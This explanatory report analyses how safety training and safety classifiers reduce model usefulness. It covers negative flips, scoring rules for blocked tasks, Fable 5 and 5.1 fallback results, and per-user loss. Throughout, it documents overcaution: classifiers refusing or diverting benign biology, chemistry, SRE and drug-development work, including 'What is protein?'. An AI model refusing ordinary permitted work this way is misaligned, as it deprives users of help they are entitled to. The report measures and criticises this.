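A score for one benchmark is still an average over its questions. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a paper on image classifiers, measures changes on individual cases. It defines a negative flip as a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of cases tested.

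Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before and after safety training, with these results:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| **Wrong before** | 35 | 165 | 200 |
| **Total** | 795 | 205 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 79.5%, a net loss of 0.5 points. The gross loss, which ignores the 35 questions the model got right only after safety training, is 4% of all questions, or 5% of those it got right before. Readers can infer very little about the gross loss from the two accuracy scores, which would be the same if training had made 5 right answers wrong and corrected none, or made 205 wrong and corrected 200.

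Real updates to language models can turn many right answers wrong while barely changing overall accuracy. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 1 and Llama 2, two generations of Meta's model, after training both for the same tasks. On HellaSwag, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 72.9%, yet 10.3% of the questions went from right to wrong. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 11.6% went from right to wrong, and accuracy again barely changed. These were general upgrades, so the results don't show how many right answers safety training turns wrong.

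*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after the kinds of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. It covers 12 benchmarks and nearly 30 combinations of model and training. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, caused low to moderate losses overall. Losses were higher on questions about culture and general knowledge, while the models correctly answered many maths questions they had previously got wrong. Larger models generally lost less.

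Harmon and colleagues point out that when a model starts getting a question wrong after training, it may still have the knowledge, but that knowledge may be harder to bring out with the same prompt. In one of their tests, a model trained for programming could answer a question about a US president and then add computer code, which made the answer hard to extract.

### When to use net loss and when to use gross loss

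Net loss is the right figure when the questions are interchangeable samples of one skill. A student who asks a model new algebra problems every day cares about the chance that the next answer is right. If safety training lowers that chance from 80% to 79.5%, she loses very little, and it doesn't matter to her which answers on the test changed.

Gross loss matters when people depend on particular answers. Harmon and colleagues argue that remembering one president doesn't make up for forgetting another. Yan and colleagues give the example of photo software that makes new mistakes on old photos, which feels like a step backwards even if it makes fewer mistakes overall. A new mistake can also harm a company that sends the same prompt every night, because the company has already checked that the old answer was right and may not check again. Echterhoff and colleagues add that users learn what a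 model can and can't do, and have to relearn it after each update.

The difference matters most when each question comes from a different person. In the example, 40 people lose an answer they used to get and 35 others gain one, and the second group's gains don't help the first. A developer can still use the net figure to judge whether the model has become better or worse overall.

However, gross loss has a serious weakness because it ignores the answers that retraining corrects. It can't be negative, and almost any retraining changes some answers, so it will nearly always be above zero. A safety measure that made 40 right answers wrong and 200 wrong answers right would have a gross loss of 4%, the same as one that only made 40 right answers wrong. Reports of gross loss should therefore also include the number of newly right answers.

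### Flips without any real change

Some negative flips are noise. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of these changes were for the worse, replacing one classifier with the other would cause new errors on 5.2% of the images without changing overall accuracy.

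Language models usually pick their words partly at random, which adds another kind of noise. If a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly each time, the chance that it is right the first time and wrong the second is p × (1 − p). Suppose it has a 50% chance of being right on 160 of the 1,000 questions and is either always right or always wrong on the rest. Running the test twice, with no training in between, would produce on average 40 newly wrong answers and 40 newly right ones. The 4% gross loss in the example could therefore come entirely from chance.

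The net loss in the example is uncertain too. If flips in both directions are equally likely, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 8.7 questions (the square root of 40 + 35), which is larger than the observed gap of 5. A rough 95% range for the change runs from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 1.2, so the test can't show whether the model got worse.

By the same check, some of the smaller losses that Huang and colleagues report could be due to chance. The 10-point loss on AIME24 after SafeChain is a net change of three questions out of 30. Even if only those three answers changed, and did so at random, all three would go from right to wrong one time in eight. The 1-point loss for the DeepSeek model is two questions out of 198. The losses from DirectRefusal are far too large to be explained by chance.

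On multiple-choice tests, a model can also guess correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens and subtract it. With four options, a model that guesses is wrong three times for each time it is right, so from 200 wrong answers they estimate about 67 lucky ones. They multiply this number by the share of questions the new model gets wrong, here 20.5%, to get about 14 flips by chance. Subtracting these leaves 26 of the original 40 flips.

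This correction is probably too small, because it assumes a lucky guess is no more likely to turn wrong than any other correct answer. If the new model guesses again on those 67 questions, it will get three quarters of them wrong, or about 50, which is more than all the flips in the example.

A more reliable method is to ask every question many times before and after training and compare how often the model is right. The analyst should use one set of runs to find the questions on which the model seems to do worse, and a new set to measure how much worse it does. If she uses the same runs for both, she will mistake some chance drops for real losses, the same error that affects a search for the worst of many benchmarks.

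Repeated runs remove the noise from random wording but not the changes that any extra training would cause. To measure those changes, a developer needs a second model that has had the same amount of training on harmless material, without the safety examples. If 4% of questions go from right to wrong after safety training and 3.5% do after the other training, most of the loss would have happened without the safety examples.

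Developers can also train a model to keep its old correct answers. Yan and colleagues rewarded a new image classifier for staying close to the old one, especially where the old one was right. Negative flips fell from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the overall error rate rose by about 0.2 points. Echterhoff and colleagues used a related method on Llama 2. Its flips on HellaSwag fell from 10.3% to 6.1%, and its accuracy rose. Neither group tried this with safety training, where developers would have to leave harmful questions out of the comparison with the old model. Otherwise, the new model could relearn the answers that the safety training was meant to remove.

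## Loss on each task when requests are blocked

A tester can mark a safety-trained model's answers right or wrong, but when a classifier blocks a request, there may be no answer to mark. The tester therefore needs a rule for blocked tasks before averaging the scores. She can count a blocked task as a failure, mark the fallback model's answer, or leave the task out.

Suppose a classifier blocks 20 of the 100 tasks in a test. The main model solves 60 of the other 80, and a fallback model solves 10 of the blocked tasks. Without the classifier, the main model would have solved 14 of the blocked tasks.

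| Rule | Score | Whose experience it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked tasks count as failures | 60 of 100 = 60% | A developer who has not set up fallback |
| The fallback model's answers count | 70 of 100 = 70% | An app user, or a developer who has set up fallback |
| Blocked tasks are left out | 60 of 80 = 75% | Someone whose work never triggers the classifier |
| *No classifier, for comparison* | 74 of 100 = 74% | A user with access to the unguarded model |

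The classifier blocks a share b of tasks, on which the unguarded model has accuracy m and the fallback model has accuracy g. This lowers overall accuracy by b × m for a user without fallback and by b × (m − g) for a user with it. In the example, these losses are 14 points and 4 points. A tester can't calculate either loss from the first three scores because both depend on m, which she doesn't know unless she can run the unguarded model.

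The gap between the fallback score and the failure score is b × g, or 10 points here. These points come from the fallback model's answers, so the gap does not measure the loss caused by the safeguard. A better fallback model widens the gap and reduces the loss to people who use fallback.

Leaving out the blocked tasks can make a guarded model look better than an unguarded one. Here the guarded model scores 75% and the unguarded model 74%, because the blocked tasks were slightly harder than the rest.

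Testers who don't choose how to handle blocked requests usually end up counting them as failures. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's program for testing models, a refusal typically scores zero, which is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task", according to the institute's guide *Fallbacks*. Testers can instead name up to three fallback models to answer refused requests, or have Inspect report an error. Using a fallback loses some information, because Anthropic's API doesn't report which kind of classifier declined a request if another model then answers it.

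### Tests of Fable 5 in June 2026

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, outside testers could not run Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, describes how the testers handled blocked tasks.

Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, published scores for Fable 5 both with Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback for refused requests and with refusals counted as failures. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, and its rank fell from second to 94th. On the company's overall index, its score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

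The GPQA scores give a range for the loss even without a test of the unguarded model. Opus 4.8 earned 37.6 points on the blocked questions, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.6% of all questions. A user without fallback lost at least 37.6 points if the unguarded model would have done at least as well as Opus 4.8 on those questions. The loss was at most 44.4 points, because no model can score above 100%. A user with fallback lost at most 6.8 points, so fallback removed most of the loss on these exam-style questions.

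Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, included fallback answers in its single score of 64.9 on the Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Opus 4.8 gave the fallback answer on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and 2% on GDPval-AA, a test of office and professional work.

Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 got about 45% of the questions diverted to it right, it contributed 4 of Fable 5's 53 points. With blocks counted as failures, Fable 5 would then have scored about 49%, still above Opus 4.8.

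*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) tests longer work. Its designers and more than 250 industry experts put together over 1,000 professional tasks in 55 fields, which an AI agent has to carry out from start to finish. The evaluators reported Fable 5's results separately for tasks it finished alone and tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8:

| Tasks | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 alone | 22.8% |
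| Diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% |
| All tasks | 22.0% |

These rates are consistent only if the safeguards diverted about 15% of tasks, but *The Batch* reports about 35%. At 15%, counting diverted tasks as failures would lower the overall score to about 19.3%.

The 5-point gap between the first two rows could mean that Opus 4.8 is weaker or that the diverted tasks were harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 provides a rough check. It passed 23.8% of tasks in the comparison with Fable 5 alone and 24.0% in the comparison over all tasks. If both models were given the same tasks in each comparison, GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the diverted tasks than on the others, so the diverted tasks were probably not harder. If Fable 5 had also passed 22.8% of the diverted tasks, its overall score would have been 0.8 points higher, which is a reasonable estimate of how much the safeguards lowered the score for a user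 with fallback on this test.

### Why the overall index barely moves

The Vals AI index hardly changed because it gives almost no weight to the subjects that the classifiers block. Vals AI's *Vals Multimodal Index* (2026) preserves the formula that the company used in June, with a few tests that the main index left out. The main index weighted finance at 2.0 and coding at 1.4, in proportion to their contribution to the US economy. It did not include GPQA, so a 38-point fall on that test had no effect on the index.

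In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company lists the four benchmarks that fallback mainly affected. Only Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work done through a computer's command line, was part of the index. It made up a quarter of the coding score, or about 10% of the total:

0.25 × 1.4 / (2.0 + 1.4) = 0.103

A fall of about 2 points on Terminal-Bench would explain the whole drop of 0.22 points in the index.

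Vals AI had rebuilt the index by September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) lists the new weights as 8.0 for finance, 5.6 for coding and 1.2 for law, so each of the three coding tests had a weight of 12.6% and each of the two legal tests about 4.1%.

In *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, then recalculated the scores, counting every task in which a fallback helped as a failure. The overall score fell 1.02 points, from 67.87% to 66.85%. Multiplying each benchmark's drop by its weight shows which benchmarks account for most of the decline.

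| Benchmark | With fallback | Assisted tasks as failures | Weight in index | Effect on index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 12.6% | −0.76 |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% | 4.1% | −0.04 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67% | 5.83% | 4.1% | −0.03 |
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% | 0% | 0 |

These effects add up to 0.83 points, and small changes in the other components presumably account for the rest. Fable 5.1 lost more than half its score on SRE Bench, which covers site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The index does not include SRE Bench, but even including it with the same weight as Terminal-Bench would have lowered the index by only about 1.5 points.

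Vals AI designed the index to estimate how useful a model could be across the economy, so none of this is a fault in it. A bank that mainly wants financial analysis can learn something from the 1-point drop, but the same figure would badly mislead a company choosing a model to diagnose server faults.

SRE Bench can also be scored under the remaining rule, which leaves out tasks where fallback models helped. Fallback models helped on 195 of the 262 tasks, leaving 67. The published scores of 23% and 11% correspond to 60 tasks solved in all and 28 solved by Fable 5.1 alone. Under the remaining rule, the same runs score 28 out of 67, or 42%.

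The 42% is not a fair estimate of how Fable 5.1 would do on the whole benchmark without classifiers. The solve rate on assisted tasks was 16%, which could reflect weaker fallback models, harder tasks or both. A tester could find out by running the fallback models on the 67 tasks that Fable 5.1 finished alone. If they also solved about 40% of those, the assisted tasks were probably harder.

### When a block affects only part of a task

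On a long task, a model may send hundreds of requests, and a classifier may block just one. Anthropic reports an extreme case from ProgramBench, in which agents must rebuild a program without seeing its source code. In tests with teams of Fable 5.1 agents, Opus 5 completed at least one turn in 72% of the runs but under 1% of all turns.

Counting assisted runs as failures would cap the score at 28%, although Fable 5.1 did nearly all the work. A low score would be accurate for a developer without fallback if the first block stopped the job. But a developer whose software retried after a block might do better, so a score recalculated from a run with fallback may differ from the score of a run without it.

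Fallback rates therefore need a unit too. In June, Artificial Analysis reported fallback on 8% of tasks for Fable 5. In September, it found that fallback models produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens on its index. A task can count as diverted even when only a small part of its output comes from the fallback model, so these figures do not show that the rate halved.

A single published score can also combine different rules for scoring blocked requests. On Toolathlon, a test of office and data tasks across many apps, Anthropic ran 324 trials of Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 partly or fully completed 11 of them, and those results counted as usual. Classifiers ended another four, which Anthropic scored as failures. Fable 5.1 passed 77.8% overall, compared with 80.6% for Opus 5, which ran without classifiers. Those four failures could account for at most 1.2 points of the 2.8-point gap.

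Using different rules to score blocked tasks can also distort a comparison between models. AutomationBench tests whether an agent can complete a business process, such as updating customer records across several apps. Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and Fable 5 scored 17.1%. But according to Anthropic's scoring note, Fable 5 got zero whenever its safeguards intervened, while an Opus model finished the blocked tasks for Fable 5.1, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the more lenient rule. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a desktop computer, both models got zero for blocked tasks, which makes the comparison fairer. By the stricter of its two measures, Fable 5.1 scored 41.7% and Fable 5 scored 36.1%.

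### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

All these tests lack a figure for the unguarded model's accuracy on blocked tasks. Anthropic can measure it, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and the Mythos version it tested had no safeguards. Anthropic's summary of results gives separate scores for the two versions on only one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. This newer version of the test has 66 tasks and emphasizes science and advanced engineering, including computational biology.

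| Model | Trials per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 10 | 60.9% |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 | 55.8% |
| Opus 5 | 15 | 52.3% |

Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1, a loss of 8.4% of the unguarded model's score. According to Anthropic's note, Opus 4.8 completed blocked cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 completed blocked biology tasks, except on OSWorld and, for Fable 5, AutomationBench. The 5.1-point gap therefore appears to be the loss for a user whose blocked tasks are completed by a fallback model, and a user without one would lose more.

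This measures the loss from the safeguards almost directly, but not precisely. Anthropic gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points for each score. If we treat the trials as independent, the difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0 to 10 points. That range accounts only for chance differences between runs, and another set of 66 tasks could also produce a different loss. The previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, scored 42% and 45%, a 3-point gap that could easily be chance.

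The 5.1-point loss is a little surprising because Opus 5 trails Mythos 5.1 by only 8.6 points. If it trailed by that much on every task, the classifiers would have had to divert about 60% of the tasks to cause this loss. The fallback models may do much worse than Mythos 5.1 on the diverted tasks, or changing models halfway through may disrupt the work. Part of the loss may also be due to chance.

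Vals AI's 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the part of the score that the fallback models earned. Anthropic's 5.1 points are similar in size but measure what users lose even with fallback.

### Which subjects the classifiers block

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test by an individual user, shows how unevenly the original classifiers blocked questions. The tester took the first 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight MMLU subjects and asked Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 each question once. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

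| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |

The blocked questions included two clear false positives, one about natural selection in giraffes and another about how many phases can coexist in a mixture of three components.

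The overall rate of 36% depends on the tester's choice of subjects. It would be 57% without mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, which the tester included because no block there could be justified. The figures for single subjects are more informative but rest on only 15 questions each. Blocks on 15 out of 15 questions are consistent with a true block rate as low as about 80%, and blocks on 0 out of 45 with a rate of up to about 6%. The test doesn't establish that the classifiers were stricter on school biology than on virology, since chance would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. The difference between biology and mathematics is far too large to be due to chance.

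A subject can also be too broad a category for measuring block rates. The classifiers blocked none of the computer security questions, which asked for textbook knowledge. Endor Labs, a software security company, tested Fable 5 on 200 tasks that involved fixing vulnerabilities and found no refusals. But Fable 5.1 needed help from fallback models on 74% of the tasks in SRE Bench, which involve no attack on anyone. The comparison is loose because these were different versions of the model with different classifiers, but it suggests that a block rate for "cybersecurity" would be a poor guide to the rate for a particular job.

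LatchBio, which makes software for analyzing biological data, found similar variation within biology when it tested Fable 5.1 in September. Over 10,552 runs, the model refused every long task and nearly all tasks about drug development or biosecurity. It never refused tasks about laboratory animals such as zebrafish and mice, and seldom refused to write analysis code. It also refused some work with no obvious danger, such as assessing how a patient's genetic variants influence the response to a drug.

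On one set of 100 drug-development tasks, Fable 5.1 answered only seven, so a score based only on the tasks it answered would be nearly useless. If it had solved five of the seven, its score would be 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 96%. The seven tasks might also be unusually easy. LatchBio concluded that it could not easily compare the abilities of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, and described examples of better reasoning instead.

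The block rate also depended on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and passes on its requests. On SpatialBench Verified, which tests analysis of gene activity in tissue samples, Fable 5.1 refused 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code and 49.3% in a harness called Pi. Opus 5 had shown the opposite pattern, with more refusals in Claude Code than in Pi on most of LatchBio's benchmarks.

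Anthropic's published score of 77.6% on SpatialBench Verified is for Mythos 5.1, not Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 solved the same share of the tasks it didn't refuse, a user without fallback would have about 65% of all tasks solved in Claude Code and 39% in Pi. Both are below the 72.5% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5. A biologist who can't use fallback might therefore be better off with Opus 5, the less capable model, though it also refuses some biology requests.

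Most refusals outside biosecurity came after Fable 5.1 had started work. In the median case, it had run four commands and produced about 1,900 tokens. A task that stops partway scores zero, like one that never starts, but the user also loses time and may have paid for the unfinished work. LatchBio recommends setting up a fallback model for this reason.

### Scores before and after a change of classifier

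Developers can change a classifier without changing the model, so a score describes a model together with its safeguards on a particular date. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* measures the effect of one such change. Mercor, which tests models on professional tasks, ran Fable 5 at launch in June and again in July, after Anthropic added a new cybersecurity classifier. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8.

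| Test | June | July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability (finding faults from a system's logs and measurements) | 69.7% | 50.3% | −19.3 |
| Integration (making software systems work together) | 61.3% | 59.3% | −2.0 |
| Professional work outside software engineering | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

Mercor combines observability and integration into one software engineering score, which fell about 10 points to 54.8%. That average describes neither kind of work well. Fable 5 still led the software ranking, 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8, so a reader who looked only at its rank would have missed the drop.

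If nothing else about the system changed, these differences measure the loss the new classifier caused for a user with fallback. They exclude the loss from classifiers already running in June. The large loss on observability fits the SRE Bench results, because both involve diagnosing problems in running systems, and a classifier may not reliably distinguish that work from an attacker's reconnaissance.

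The school biology result, 15 of 15 questions blocked, also comes from the launch version. Anthropic later adjusted the biology classifiers, so the same questions could get a different result today.

Benchmarks also change, and comparing scores from different versions of a test doesn't isolate the effect of a classifier. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in June and 62 in September, but by then Artificial Analysis was using newer versions of several tests. On the Vals AI index, Fable 5 scored 75.14% in June and Fable 5.1 scored 67.87% in September, after a major revision of the index.

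## Loss per user

A benchmark measures how a safeguard affects tasks that a tester chose, but users choose their own tasks, so the same safeguard can make a model much less useful for one user than for another. Developers usually publish block rates per request or per session, and readers can't convert either into a rate per user without knowing how the blocks are spread across users.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It also said that Fable 5's performance was effectively the same as Mythos 5's in sessions without a fallback. Anthropic did not say in the announcement what share of users had experienced a fallback.

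### From sessions to users

Suppose the rate was exactly 5% and 1,000 users had 20 sessions each, so fallback occurred in 1,000 of the 20,000 sessions. Those sessions could all belong to 50 users who had a fallback every time, or each of the 1,000 users could have had one fallback. The safeguards would have affected 5% of users in the first case and 100% in the second.

If every session had the same 5% chance of a fallback, regardless of the user, 36% of users (0.95²⁰) would get through all 20 sessions without one, and the other 64% would have at least one. The share of users affected would rise with the number of sessions counted, from 23% after five sessions to 99% after 100, so a figure for users "ever affected" means little unless it states the period it covers.

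The range gets wider if some people use the system more than others. If 1% of users had 105 sessions each and the rest had 20, that 1% could account for all the fallbacks.

In practice, the chance differs between users because each person keeps asking about the same subjects. In the small test of MMLU questions described earlier, Fable 5's classifiers blocked all 15 school biology questions and none of the 15 in mathematics. A student who uses the model for biology homework will get fallbacks week after week, while a student who uses it for mathematics may never get one. The classifiers also read files, so a project folder that triggers them once may trigger them again in later sessions.

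If qᵤ is user u's own chance of a fallback in each session, and everyone has n sessions, then

share of users ever affected = 1 − mean of (1 − qᵤ)ⁿ

For a given average rate, this share is highest when qᵤ is the same for every user. If fallbacks move from a user who rarely has them to one who already has many, the first user may drop out of the count, while little changes for the second. Differences between users therefore lower the share below 64%, and the users who remain in the count lose more.

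The table compares a system where every user has a 5% chance of a fallback with one where 10% of users have a 41% chance and the rest have a 1% chance.

| Measure over 20 sessions | Same chance for everyone | Higher chance for a tenth of users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a fallback | 5% | 5% |
| Users with at least one fallback | 64% | 26% |
| Users with a fallback in more than a quarter of their sessions | 0.03% | 9% |
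| Fallback rate among the most affected tenth of users | 15% | 41% |
| Fallback rate for those same users over their next 20 sessions | 5% | 41% |

If every user has the same chance of a fallback, the most affected tenth had bad luck and their rate returns to 5% in the next 20 sessions, but if the chances differ, the same people are affected again. A developer could tell the two patterns apart by following one month's most affected users through the next month. However, some of them will have learned to avoid fallbacks. For example, a virologist who selects Opus from the start no longer causes any, but she still goes without Fable 5's answers.

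Anthropic's figure also includes fallbacks on harmful requests, which don't count as a loss. It predates the extra classifier added when the model returned on 1 July (Montti, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*).

### Who gets the fallbacks

Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* (2026), by an industry analyst, objects that the "less than 5%" figure hides whose work the safeguards affect. It argues that a tiny share of use can include the customers who matter most to a frontier model, such as AI labs, chip designers and security researchers. The article has no data on who those users were. The objection is arithmetically sound, but how far it applies probably depends on the subject.

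At launch, the biology classifiers were broad enough to catch people with no connection to the field. A journalist reporting for Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker model. He asked again soon afterwards and got a normal answer. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* noted that examples of triggered filters were already spreading online and that the filters appeared quite sensitive.

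Nobody can estimate a rate from such examples, because people share the questions that trigger a filter and not the thousands that don't. But plenty of people occasionally ask about a symptom or help a child with homework, so biology fallbacks in June probably affected many users once or twice each, and a much smaller number of biologists in most of their sessions. A count of affected users would consist mainly of the occasional askers, although the biologists had far more to lose.

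Fallbacks on narrow professional subjects probably affect fewer people, but affect each of them more often. The clearest example is Anthropic's restriction on helping others build frontier models.

### The limits on frontier model development

In the original system card, Anthropic estimated that its safeguards on frontier model development would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*).

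The safeguards affect 0.03% of all requests, or three in every 10,000. The loss to the affected organisations depends on their share of all requests. If that share is s, and all the affected requests come from these organisations, the safeguards affect 0.03% ÷ s of their requests.

| Share of all traffic that these organisations send | Share of their requests affected |
|---|---|
| 0.03% | 100% |
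| 0.1% | 30% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 3% | 1% |

If these organisations make up 0.1% of customers, the 30% figure applies if they use the system as much as an average customer, and the 1% figure applies if they use it thirty times as much. Companies that train large models probably use it more than average, so 30% looks too high. Both figures are also upper estimates, because "concentrated" allows some of the affected requests to come from other customers. Even so, the range is wide enough that the published estimate could mean either a minor nuisance or a serious obstacle.

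Counting by organisation can hide losses too. Suppose the safeguards affect 1% of a company's requests, and the team that trains its models sends 2% of the company's requests. If all the affected requests come from that team, it loses full help on half its requests, and the rest of the company is unaffected. Some organisations are software firms that pass on requests from thousands of their own customers. Counting such a firm as one user understates how many people the safeguards affect.

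Users could not have measured their own losses under the original design. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers without telling anyone, by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, instead of handing the request to Opus. Constellation Research pointed out that a user who got a poor answer would not know whether the prompt was weak, the task was hard or the provider had reduced the model's ability. According to Fortune (2026), critics felt this broke a basic expectation that a tool will either do what it is asked or notify the user that it won't.

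Anthropic dropped the hidden version within two days of launch and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company explained why it had first hidden the safeguards. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can have a narrower target and produce very few false positives.

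By that reasoning, the visible version may affect more than 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic's revised description of the safeguard contains no estimate of the traffic or organisations affected, only a statement that the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". That could be true even if a few teams lost most of the model's help. The change may have increased the number of people affected while reducing the harm to each, since a user who sees a fallback notice can take the question elsewhere.

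### The August update to the biology classifiers

In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on narrower rules. In its testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The effect on all fallbacks is smaller and differs by product. If biology accounts for a share b of the fallbacks on a product, and the other fallbacks don't change, then

fall in total fallbacks = 0.85 × b

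On a chat app where biology caused 80% of fallbacks, total fallbacks would fall by 68%. On a coding tool where biology caused 10%, they would fall by 8.5%, and most users who had been getting fallbacks would notice little change.

If a developer reports how much total fallbacks fell on one product, readers can divide that figure by 0.85 to estimate biology's share of fallbacks on that product. This assumes that the 85% cut applied equally to every product, which is doubtful. People probably use a chat app for everyday health questions, which the new rules allow, while programmers who work on biological data may ask for things that the rules still block. If total fallbacks on a coding tool fell by 10%, biology's share would have been 12% with an 85% cut in biology fallbacks, but 50% with a cut of only 20%.

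The update also helped some users far more than others. Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks for people asking everyday health questions or learning about biology, and more support for healthcare professionals. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

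For example, suppose there are 1,000 users over one week. Before the update, 850 of them have one biology fallback each and ten researchers have 15 each, for a total of 1,000 fallbacks. The update removes all 850 fallbacks in the first group and none of the researchers' 150.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Biology fallbacks | 1,000 | 150 |
| Users with at least one | 860 | 10 |
| Average among users with at least one | 1.2 | 15 |
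| Average among the most affected 1% of users | 15 | 15 |

Fallbacks drop by exactly 85%, and 850 people no longer have any. This is a real improvement, but the ten researchers have as many fallbacks as before. The third row is misleading because nobody is worse off, yet the average rises almost thirteenfold when it no longer includes the people with small losses. An average over a fixed share of all users, as in the last row, avoids this problem.

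The real update can't have been quite so clear-cut, since Anthropic says some false positives remain on very low-risk requests. But LatchBio's tests in September, a month after the update, support the general picture, because Fable 5.1 refused nearly all drug-development tasks.

A count of fallbacks also doesn't measure changes in how much each one worsens the answer. By August, Fable 5 was sending biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. If Opus 5 gives better answers, the remaining fallbacks worsened answers less than before, even for the ten researchers.

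The later change to the cybersecurity safeguards probably affected users just as unevenly. Anthropic attributes part of the 60% cut in false positives to letting users ask Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities. Users still cannot ask it to develop exploits, the code that takes advantage of those vulnerabilities. A programmer who checks her own company's software may gain a lot from this change. A penetration tester, whom clients pay to attack their systems, may gain much less because the job often requires proving that a flaw is exploitable.

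Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, a form of trusted access, gives life science professionals access to models whose safeguards allow more biology work. A researcher who joins could go from losing most of the model's help to losing very little, while the average loss over all users would hardly change.

### What to include in a per-user report

A developer who wanted to publish the loss per user would need several statistics. The share of users who had at least one fallback in a stated period, such as a month, measures how widespread a safeguard's effects are, but it counts the journalist who asked about protein the same as a virologist who can't use the model for her work.

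The share of users who lose more than a set fraction of their sessions, such as a quarter, measures how many people can't rely on the system. It depends heavily on the cut-off, because it includes a user who loses 26% of her sessions but not one who loses 24%. The developer could therefore publish the share at several cut-offs, such as 1%, 10%, 25% and 50%. The average loss among the most affected 1% of users then shows how severe losses get beyond the highest cut-off.

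All of these should measure lost usefulness where possible, because a session that falls back to Opus is rarely useless. If 41% of a user's sessions fall back to Opus 4.8, and Opus handles those sessions from start to finish with answers 70% as useful as Fable 5's, she loses about 12% of Fable 5's usefulness.

The report should also include the time lost per interruption, which varies widely. A user who gets fifty notices in a month and spends a minute on each loses less than an hour in total. A single block can take ten hours if it stops a long job just after the user starts it at ten in the evening and the user doesn't find out until eight the next morning. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that harmless requests had triggered the safeguards for various users and that some sessions had stopped in the middle of a task. A median would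 not show delays like the ten-hour one, so the report should also give the longest delays.

Anthropic could compile much of this, though not for every customer. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic required 30-day retention of all traffic on models of this class, partly to find and reduce false positives. With Fable 5.1, it began offering eligible customers zero data retention and announced a system that will let business customers store the data in infrastructure they control. Reviewers could sample users whose data the company still holds, read their blocked requests and remove the harmful ones from the count. Time lost would be harder to measure, because the company can see when a session stopped but not what the user did next.

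Business customers can fill in some of these gaps. A company could match the API's records of refusals and fallbacks to individual employees and ask them how long each interruption lasted.

### What a block costs at work

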